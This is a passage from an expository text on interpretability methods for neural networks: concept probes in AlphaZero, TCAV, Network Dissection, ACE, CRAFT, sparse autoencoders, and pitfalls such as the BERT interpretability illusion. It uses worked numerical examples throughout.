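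Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, criticise the same assumption from the side of philosophy and statistics. They list the belief that networks accidentally learn human concepts among the misconceptions of the field, and give several reasons to doubt it:

- Some training methods, such as dropout, penalise a network for relying too much on single units, so it spreads information over many of them.
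- A unit in a bird classifier may be active when wings are present, yet removing it may hardly change the network's answers.
- People share concepts partly because they have to communicate with each other, and the training of these networks included no such requirement.
- A simple classification task may not need abstract concepts, because a network can find shortcuts.

A feature visualisation doesn't prove what a unit represents. A picture with wing-like parts may also contain small shapes that people overlook but the network uses, so the unit may not represent wings.

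The first two reasons count against looking for concepts in single units, but a network could still represent wings with a combination of units. The third is more fundamental, although it applies less to language models, which learn from what people write to each other. A network trained without any human examples is a better test of it than an image classifier, whose training labels are human categories.

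### Known concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A separate search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations before the program chooses a move.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that chess players already use. The team included Kim and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They expressed each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, the function for "bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Some functions came from Stockfish 8,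 a chess engine whose programmers had written ideas such as king safety into its code. The team wrote another 116.

For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They trained a new probe for every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's million-step training. They also trained comparison probes on the raw input, on the untrained network and on random labels. If a probe did equally well on the raw input, the network's computation would have added nothing.

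Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, the probes' accuracy rose quickly over the first ten or so of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. So many human concepts became easier to read from the network, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play.

To connect the concepts with the output, the team fitted a formula that predicts the network's estimate of the outcome:

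predicted outcome = tanh(weighted sum of the concepts + constant)

Here tanh is a curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the only concepts were differences in the number of pieces, the weights came close to the values chess players traditionally give the pieces. With six broader concepts from Stockfish, material and space had a measurable weight after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important later. "Imbalance", a score for the mix of pieces on each side, had a weight close to zero, so the output hardly used it even though probes could read it from early layers.

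The study also found signs of what the list left out. As AlphaZero got stronger, its representation first became more like Stockfish's threat score, then less like it. The levelling off halfway through the network suggests that later layers either choose moves or compute things that weren't on the list. The team also broke the activations into factors without labels, and most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained.

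Even a concept that fitted well wasn't an exact match. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They suggested that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little, whereas in Stockfish the search does this.

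These results count against a strong version of Freiesleben and König's view, since a network can come to represent human concepts without needing to communicate with people. But the probes and the fitted formula show only correlations, because the team didn't change the activations to see whether the moves would change. They also left AlphaZero's search out of the study.

### New concepts from AlphaZero

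McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. A team with several of the same authors, including Kim, took up this question in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, and published the journal version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The team looked for chess ideas in M − H and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

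They call each idea a concept from the start and represent it as a direction in one layer. In the terms used so far, that direction is a feature, and it counts as a concept only if people can learn to recognise it.

To find a direction, they used AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The team looked for a direction *v* such that, at each step,

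*v* · (activations on the preferred line) is higher than *v* · (activations on a rejected line)

Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours directions that use few units. They also reversed the condition to find things that AlphaZero avoids.

Many directions can explain a single comparison. Suppose a preferred position has the activations (2, 3, 5) and a rejected one has (1, 1, 5). Either of the first two units alone could explain the choice. If a second rejected position has (4, 1, 5), the first unit is ruled out, because it is higher there than in the preferred position. The team therefore compared each preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points.

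They concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and then filtered the candidate ideas twice. The first filter kept only ideas that another network could learn. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. In the examples they reported, training on these positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

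The second filter was for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the better match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions. The filter is useful, but a direction could pass it even if some human player has already had the idea.

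The last test used four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles for three or four of the discovered ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without names or explanations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
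| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to e3. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which worked because Black's king had been weakened. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this idea before the training and two of four new ones afterwards.

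All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. Results got better for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. If each idea counts as one observation, the counts of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero.

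A bigger problem is that the study had no control condition for the grandmasters. The team did include one for the network that learned from AlphaZero's positions, by also training it on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves when solving AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. The method is also limited to ideas that a single direction can represent, and they note that it looks for only one idea to explain each plan.

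The two AlphaZero studies therefore support different parts of Kim's picture. Together they provide good evidence that M and H overlap and some evidence for M − H, but the ideas the grandmasters learned can't have been completely alien to them, since they learned them from a few examples.

### Questions about a named concept

An incomplete list of concepts matters less when the question is about one concept. Someone auditing a hiring model for gender bias needs to know whether gender affects its decisions, and a description of everything else in the model would not answer that.

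Taparia and colleagues faced such a question with a network that classified celebrities as blonde or not blonde, a task in which earlier work had found gender bias. Their program usually took its starting words from the class images, but to study gender they had to add "female face" and "male face" themselves. Female faces were more important for "blonde" than male faces. However, for "male face" the program began to generate men with long blond hair, so the result reflected hair as well as gender. Fixed sets of photographs of men and women with similar hair would have given a clearer answer.

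A fixed concept also makes it possible to compare networks. "Bishop pair" means the same thing for every chess network, so McGrath and colleagues could follow the same concepts through layers and stages of training, and repeat the measurements on another training run. This was useful because the runs could differ a lot. In one well-known opening, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply for Black and the other two strongly preferred another. By contrast, unit 379 in GoogLeNet has no natural counterpart in another network, or even in a second copy trained from different starting weights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* leaves open how to find the units in two networks that correspond most closely.

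Other people can repeat a test if they have the same examples and settings, but changing the settings can change the result. In one layer of ResNet-50, Taparia and colleagues got an average TCAV score of 0.60 for "dotted" over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.54. With a different linear classifier, the score was 0.00 every time, which is more repeatable but not necessarily correct.

Named concepts also fit Kim's own advice that researchers developing a method should ask what question it answers. "Does gender affect this decision?" is a clear question, and further experiments can expose a wrong answer.

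### Putting a discovered feature into words

Starting from features instead of concepts avoids having to guess in advance which concepts matter, but someone still has to work out what each feature means, and people can do this for only some of them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that it would take hours to understand all the channels that slightly affect a single output. Whoever chooses which features to examine first will probably leave something out too.

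The interpreter's expectations also influence the choice of a name. Schut and colleagues described the idea behind the bishop move as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, a description that would fit a great deal of good chess. They admitted that it wasn't clear what their two example puzzles had in common, and that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have. To understand the new concept better, they mapped how its direction relates to a list of known concepts, some labelled by people and others taken from Stockfish.

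Poupart (2024) had the same difficulty with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. Poupart extracted features that should differ between good and bad lines of play, and interpreted some of them by looking at the boards that activated them most. One feature seemed to represent a "rook threat". On one of these boards, a rook could give check, and on another, a rook could take a knight.

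"Rook threat" is a reasonable name, but "active rook" or "good square for a rook" would fit those two boards as well. Poupart had picked the features and boards by hand, and a chess player who looks for familiar ideas in them is likely to find some. Language models can now suggest names automatically, but Poupart worried that this would add another black box, and thought a person might always have to be involved. The name can be tested, but someone has to collect new boards with the concept already in mind. If the feature represents rook threats, it should be active on boards where a rook threatens something and inactive on similar boards where it doesn't.

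## Methods that combine discovered features with concept tests

Feature interpretation supplies a name for a feature, such as "rook threat", and a concept test is then needed to check whether the name is accurate. The researchers who developed feature visualisation and TCAV began borrowing from each other almost immediately.

### What the two groups took from each other

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated how much each channel had contributed to a label. For each unit they calculated

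attribution = activation × gradient of the logit with respect to that activation

and combined the results for each channel. This is the earlier formula for contribution, with a baseline of zero. In the three-unit layer, with activations (2, 1, 5) and gradient (0.5, −0.25, 1), the attributions are 1, −0.25 and 5. Their interface showed the channels with the largest attributions as feature visualisations, so a reader could see that a floppy-ear picture had counted towards "Labrador retriever". Pointing at a picture brought up a map of where in the photograph the channel was active.

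The article calls channel attribution similar to the work of Kim and colleagues, whose method, TCAV, uses learned combinations of channels instead of single ones. Channel attribution estimates how much a channel contributes to the output by multiplying the gradient by the channel's activation. TCAV measures the output's sensitivity to a concept by multiplying the gradient by the CAV, which leaves out how strongly the photograph activates that direction. For the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the sensitivity is 0.1. Multiplying it by the photograph's activation along that direction, which is 2, gives an attribution of 0.2.

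Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suspected that no existing attribution method was quite right. When features interact non-linearly, the attribution can depend on the path used to add them. They trusted attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear, and found attribution more consistent for high-level features than for pixels.

In the other direction, Kim and colleagues visualised their CAVs with the Distill group's DeepDream code, using each CAV as the direction to maximise. The CAVs for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that resembled those things. In their acknowledgements, they also thank "Christopher", presumably Olah, for sharing early work on attribution to meaningful channels.

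Visualising a CAV can reveal a badly chosen set of examples before anyone relies on the score. In the invented zebra classifier, where all the striped examples were on grass, the visualisation would probably have shown both stripes and grass.

### Labels from a fixed list

Before either group published, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined the two approaches differently in *Network Dissection*. They started from units, as feature visualisation does, but took the names from a fixed list that came with a dataset called Broden. Its images have labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The team's program compared every unit with 1,197 concepts.

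For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions in the whole dataset. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, marks the pixels above that level, and compares them with the pixels that carry a concept's label:

intersection over union (IoU) = pixels in both sets / pixels in at least one set

Both counts are totals over many images. Suppose a unit marks 500 pixels, 800 pixels have the label "striped", and 300 are in both sets. The union is 500 + 800 − 300 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.3. If 4,000 pixels have the label "grass" and the unit marks 100 of them, the IoU is 100/4,400, or about 0.02. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04, so this unit counts as a detector for stripes but not for grass. If a unit passed the threshold for several concepts, they kept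 only the one with the highest IoU, so GoogLeNet's cat-and-car unit would be labeled with only one concept.

Raters checked the names by looking at the image patches that most activated each unit in AlexNet, an older classifier the team had trained to recognise places. Among units with an agreed human interpretation, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer and 37 per cent in the first. For names written by people, the figures were 91 and 82 per cent. The team blamed the poor first-layer result on Broden, which had too few words for simple colours and textures.

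The best-known result is that single units match more concepts than random mixtures of units do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that units are far more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of directions. This is good evidence for looking at units first, though a carefully chosen set of other directions might do better still.

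Other comparisons need more caution. ResNet detected the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no newer network easier to interpret than GoogLeNet in their human tests. The measures differ because Bau and colleagues counted concepts across a whole layer, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. The count rose when they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units.

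### When the right label is missing

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit gets a poor score if it detects something that Broden doesn't include. It may also get a plausible but wrong name. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. Their method, INVERT, needs only labels for whole images. For each concept, it estimates the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, then picks the concept with the highest probability.

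Using ImageNet's classes and broader categories, INVERT labeled unit 154 in a ResNet-18 "African chameleon". After the team added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with a probability of 0.99. The chameleon label had also passed their significance test, which checks whether images of chameleons affect the unit differently from other images. A label can pass this test even if a much better one is missing from the candidates.

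The team also found that the unit is one of the three with the largest weights for the class "carton", along with a unit that INVERT named "box". An analyst who believed the original label would have wondered why chameleons help the network recognise cartons, and might have looked for a better name. But Bykov and colleagues already knew from earlier work that ImageNet classifiers respond to Chinese watermarks, and the correct label was on the list because people had thought to add it.

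### Concepts from image segments

The TCAV paper ended with a call for ways to identify concepts automatically. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, including Been Kim, proposed one called ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE cuts about 50 images of one class into segments at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, records the activations, and clusters segments with similar activations. It then discards segments that fit their cluster badly and uses each cluster as a set of concept examples for TCAV.

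Nobody has to name a concept before the search. In Inception V3, the important clusters for police vans showed tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant. For the class "basketball", players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images inspected for that class contained a jersey.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. The participants were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's clusters and 97 per cent with concepts that people had labelled by hand. When they had to choose between a cluster and a random set of segments, they picked the cluster as more meaningful 95.6 per cent of the time. They agreed much less about names. On average, only a little over half used the most common word for a cluster or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face"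 or "head". It can therefore be unclear which concept TCAV has tested, even when the cluster is coherent.

The team also changed the images to test whether high-scoring clusters affected the network's classifications. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. In another test, they pasted segments from a class's top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, the network still chose the right class more than 80 per cent of the time. These tests give better evidence of an effect than the TCAV score alone, although a few patches on a blank background look little like a photograph.

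ACE can miss concepts that don't fit into a segment, such as the number of legs or the arrangement of parts. Each segment belongs to only one cluster, so a patch of striped fabric can't count as both stripes and clothing. The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that runs ACE with TCAV, makes ten per class by default.

### Concepts as parts of a sum

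Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoided the one-cluster limit by treating each piece of an image as a mixture. They took rectangular crops from images that the network had assigned to a class, including those it had assigned wrongly, since they wanted to explain the network and not the labels. Then they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a small set of directions such that

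activations of a crop ≈ amount 1 × direction 1 + amount 2 × direction 2 + …

where no number may be negative. With the directions (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), for instance, a crop with activations (2, 7, 3) contains 2 of the first and 3 of the second. Since nothing can be subtracted, the parts can't cancel each other out.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had used the same factorisation to group channels, but they had to compute new groups for every photograph, whereas CRAFT's directions apply to a whole class. To interpret a direction, a user looks at the crops where it is strongest and at a feature visualisation of it. If the direction is still unclear, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the concept may split into clearer parts.

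CRAFT measures importance by multiplying each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. Suppose the output is

4 × first random number + 3 × second random number

The variances are in the ratio 4² to 3², so the indices are 16/25 = 0.64 and 9/25 = 0.36. Changing the 3 to −3 would not change them, because a Sobol index gives only the size of an effect, whereas a TCAV score gives only its direction. Reducing the amounts towards zero also reveals concepts that a gradient misses when the output is saturated.

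Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and found that the logit dropped faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. This supports the Sobol index, but the comparison favours it because the index is itself computed by partly removing concepts.

In one experiment, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 non-experts looked for the odd one out among five crops from images of the same class. With concepts from the first factorisation, the experts were right 70 per cent of the time and the non-experts 61 per cent. With sub-concepts from an earlier layer, the figures were 75 and 67 per cent, and only the non-experts' gain was statistically significant. These figures are well below ACE's 99 per cent, but the tasks differed, and an intruder from the same class may be harder to spot.

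The most useful test measured whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied images with the network's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for new images. The three tasks used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a leaf classifier that is hard for non-experts to follow, and a classifier of two kinds of fox that makes complicated mistakes. The table gives participants' accuracy in per cent, averaged over three sessions. Grad-CAM is a heatmap method.

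| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| ACE | 71 | 79 | 47 |
| CRAFT | 94 | 86 | 52 |

CRAFT helped a lot with the biased classifier. Part of the benefit came from its maps of where each concept appeared, since accuracy was about 85 per cent without them. For leaves, its lead over the heatmaps was small. For foxes, people did better with no explanation than with any of the three in the table, and no other method tested beat that baseline. This is discouraging because people often use explanations to understand a network's mistakes.

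### Discover first, then name

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image by scoring it on named concepts and then choosing a class from a weighted sum of the scores. Its user can see exactly how much each concept contributed. Usually a person or a language model picks the concepts in advance, and the network may be unable to detect some of them.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reversed the order. They first used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the image vectors of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors and give matching pairs similar vectors. They then named each feature with the word, from a list of 20,000 common English words, whose CLIP vector was closest in direction to the feature. Finally, they trained linear classifiers on the named features.

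With one version of CLIP, the bottleneck classifier was 72.9 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 73.3 per cent for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's vectors, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. Swapping the names around wouldn't change the accuracy, so the names have to be tested separately.

Rao and colleagues asked people to judge the features and their names. The images that most activated a feature usually had more in common than those for CLIP's own units, and the names were more accurate. Features that didn't closely match any word were less consistent, and some features showed a clear concept but had the wrong name. The names also depended on the word list. Two features were named "bridge". When the team removed that word, their names became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge.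 When the team added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, the features got those names instead.

A further experiment tested whether people could use the names to choose which features a classifier should rely on. The team trained a classifier on pictures in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water, then tested it on pictures with all four combinations. It was 82.8 per cent accurate overall but only 57.5 per cent accurate for water birds on land. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised these figures to 89.4 and 71.3 per cent, while removing those concepts instead lowered them to 60.8 and 28.8 per cent. The names had therefore allowed people to find features that carried information about the birds. Accuracy for water birds on land was still well below the 91.4 per cent for water birds on water, so the background probably still had some influence.

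Researchers have continued to work on combinations of this kind. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers recent ways of explaining large vision models, describes CRAFT's full procedure, and the 2026 method *ConEx* maps where in an image the concepts behind its CAVs appear. These publications give little evidence of how often anyone uses the methods to check a deployed network.

### Searching for a concept and confirming it

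A program that tries hundreds of directions will find some that look important by chance. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) compares the problem to genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes for a link to a disease and expect almost none to be linked. If a program tests 500 directions that have no effect, using a significance threshold of 5 per cent, it will report about 25 false discoveries.

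One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *j* with

*j* × 0.05 / 500

if the target rate is 5 per cent. The limit is 0.0001 for the smallest p-value and 0.001 for the tenth. The procedure finds the last p-value that is within its limit and accepts that one and all the smaller ones.

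TCAV scores were awkward for this purpose because, for some directions, every image in a class had a positive sensitivity, which gave a p-value of zero. Janik and Sankaran therefore used the spread of the sensitivities, with a related method for controlling false discoveries. They tested this on 500 random directions in a small network that sorted points on a square into three classes. The selected directions mostly matched the boundaries between classes, which is encouraging, though the setting was very simple.

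They compared their approach to exploratory data analysis, in which an analyst looks through data for patterns worth investigating. Confirmatory analysis instead tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. TCAV is confirmatory if the analyst chooses the concept "striped" in advance, but exploratory when ACE runs it on every cluster and reports the highest scores.

A concept found by a search needs a test on fresh data because the search tends to select concepts whose scores are high by chance. Suppose 100 clusters all have a true TCAV score of 0.5, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest measured score will be about 0.63 on average. With new photographs, that cluster's score will probably fall back to around 0.5. Controlling the false discovery rate limits such mistakes, but the scores of the selected clusters still tend to be too high.

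The cluster's name also needs to be tested on new data, because someone chose it to fit the images that the search produced. To test whether jerseys matter for "basketball", an analyst could collect new photographs of jerseys, train a CAV on them, and calculate the score with basketball photographs that were not used in the search. If the score is low, the original cluster may have represented something else, such as bright fabric or large numbers.

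Basketball and jerseys would still nearly always appear together in new photographs from the same source. To find out which one the network responds to, the analyst therefore also needs pictures of basketball without jerseys and of jerseys in other sports.

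## Sparse autoencoders and the naming of their features

Polysemantic units, like GoogLeNet's detector for cats and cars, occur in language models as well as image classifiers. Interpreting units one at a time works badly in such networks, so researchers who start from features now mostly look for directions in a layer's activation space. That space has infinitely many directions, so the researchers need a way to choose which to examine.

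### The superposition hypothesis

Most methods for choosing directions rely on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents features as directions in a layer, and the layer has more features than units. A layer can have only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has units, but a large layer can have far more directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

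An invented layer with two units and three features shows how this could work:

- music: (−1, 0)
- law: (0.6, 0.8)
- weather: (0.6, −0.8)

The first unit is polysemantic, because both law and weather raise it. A text that contains law with strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4), and multiplying these by the three directions gives −3 for music, 5 for law and −1.4 for weather. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only law, at its original strength of 5.

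This works because the text has a single topic. A text about both law and weather, each with strength 5, produces (6, 0), and the law and weather readings both drop to 3.6. With all three topics at strength 5, those two readings drop to 0.6. Superposition therefore requires sparse features, meaning that only a few are active for any one input.

Polysemantic units fit the hypothesis but don't prove it. A layer with only two features would also have polysemantic units if neither feature lined up with a unit. A unit may also look like a mixture because it represents a single concept that the viewer doesn't know.

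People seem to find learned directions easier to understand than single units. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this on 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly, used CRAFT to split the activations into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did a version of Borowski and colleagues' two-photograph task, with photographs as the references for each unit or direction.

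Across three experiments with 560 participants, directions were easier to interpret than units, especially in the deepest layers. When the team ablated units and directions, they found that directions also mattered more to the output. The task favors sets of photographs that have a lot in common, which gives an advantage to a direction fitted to one group of a unit's photographs. Participants didn't have to say what the photographs had in common, so the experiments don't show that people would name a direction correctly.

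### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature activations *f*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from that list. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method that uses an SAE to find where language models perform differently, has the standard form:

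*f* = ReLU(encoder weights × *x* + encoder constants)

rebuilt *x* = decoder weights × *f* + decoder constants

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own set of decoder weights, and these are its direction. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to reduce a loss, which in the classic version is

loss = squared length of (*x* − rebuilt *x*) + λ × sum of the feature activations

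The first part penalises reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features or using them strongly. Newer SAEs often replace this second penalty with a top-k rule. They keep the *k* largest feature activations, set the rest to zero and train on the reconstruction error.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions for music, law and weather, with all constants at zero, and receives the activations (2, 4). If it uses only law, the best activation is 4.4, which gives

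4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52)

The squared error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. If it uses music at 1 and law at 5, the reconstruction is exact:

1 × (−1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 4)

With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.64 + 0.44 = 1.08 for law alone and 0.6 for the mixture, so the mixture is better. With λ = 1, they are 5.04 and 6, so law alone is better. A top-k rule with *k* = 1 would also rule out the mixture. So the researcher's choice of setting partly determines whether the text is "about law" or "about law with a little music".

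### Finding a feature and naming it

Training an SAE finds a direction that helps to rebuild activations, but a person or another model has to work out what the direction means and name it. Reports of SAE results often do not separate these two steps, as in the phrase "found a feature for law". The name can be wrong even if the direction is real. A sensible name also doesn't guarantee that another SAE would find the same direction.

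SAEs can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually use a language model to name them. The model gets texts that strongly activate a feature, with the activations marked, and writes a description. A second copy of the model gets only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on other texts. The description's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations, for example by their correlation.

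Suppose the texts that activate a feature most strongly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Three descriptions of the feature fit those texts equally well, but its activations on other texts distinguish between them. The numbers are invented.

| Text about | Real activation | "Bridges" | "The Golden Gate Bridge" | "San Francisco landmarks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
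| Brooklyn Bridge | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Alcatraz | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Correlation with real activation | | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

"The Golden Gate Bridge" is the description that fits best, although it doesn't explain why the feature activates on Alcatraz. The result depends on which texts the test includes. Without the text about the Brooklyn Bridge, the test wouldn't show that "bridges" is too broad, and the best description would seem to fit perfectly if the text about Alcatraz were left out.

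GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 units in GPT-2, an early language model. The descriptions explained more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 units, or 1.7 per cent. Many of the others were probably polysemantic, which is one reason to name SAE features instead of units.

### The BERT illusion

A feature's name can also be misleading because all the texts used to choose it came from one source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this by accident while looking for meaningful units in BERT's last layer, as they report in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

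The sentences that most activated unit 221 followed a different pattern in each of three sets of text. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking documents, cards or a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had seen only one set would have given the unit a clear name, but the name would have depended on the set.

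The team then showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four collections of text, without telling them how it had chosen the sentences. Some sets strongly activated a unit, some strongly activated a random direction, and some were random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the units, 82 per cent of the random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

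The result for random directions is the most worrying. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, so they have something in common whether or not the direction means anything. In another collection, the furthest sentences lie in a different region and have something else in common. The annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, averaging from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

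Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of the unit-word pairs they tested. Chance would produce about 1.7 per cent in a single collection, and almost none in all four. But the words were mostly very common ones, such as "can" and "is", and a reader would be unlikely to spot such a trend in the ten sentences with the highest activation.

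The study used one vector per sentence and did not use an SAE. SAE directions may be less prone to the illusion than random ones because they are selected for sparsity. But naming an SAE feature from the texts that activate it most strongly in one collection relies on the same kind of evidence, so anyone who does this should at least repeat it on a different collection.

### Features that change between runs

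An SAE starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose also found differences between SAEs in several layers of three language models. Top-k SAEs depended more on the starting weights than SAEs with the classic penalty, even when both were equally sparse.

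Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. A feature that appears in one SAE training run but not in a second may still have had a good name in the first. But saying "the model has a feature for this" then describes that particular SAE as much as it describes the model.

Reconstruction error is a separate problem, and a small error can matter a lot. In the worked example, describing (2, 4) with law alone loses only 3.2 per cent of the vector's squared length. Suppose the next layer computes

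logit = −0.8 × first unit + 0.6 × second unit

The logit is 0.8 with the original activations and 0 with the reconstruction. The SAE reconstructs nearly all of the activation vector but omits everything this logit depends on. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of the network's behaviour an SAE's features explain.

The training data also limits what an SAE can find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If an SAE were trained only on images of zebras in grass, nothing in its training would favor separate features for stripes and grass.

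### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE may replace a general feature of a smaller one with several specific features, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some of the inputs it should cover because more specific features activate instead. Chanin and colleagues studied both problems in *A is for Absorption*.

The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to combine concepts that occur together into one feature. Let "pet" be the direction (1, 0) and "dog" the direction (0, 1), so that a text about a pet dog produces (1, 1). An SAE with both features can rebuild this exactly, with activations that add up to 2. A single "pet dog" feature along the diagonal can do the same with an activation of about 1.41, so it has a lower penalty. If "pet cat" gets its own feature in the same way, no feature is active for all pets.

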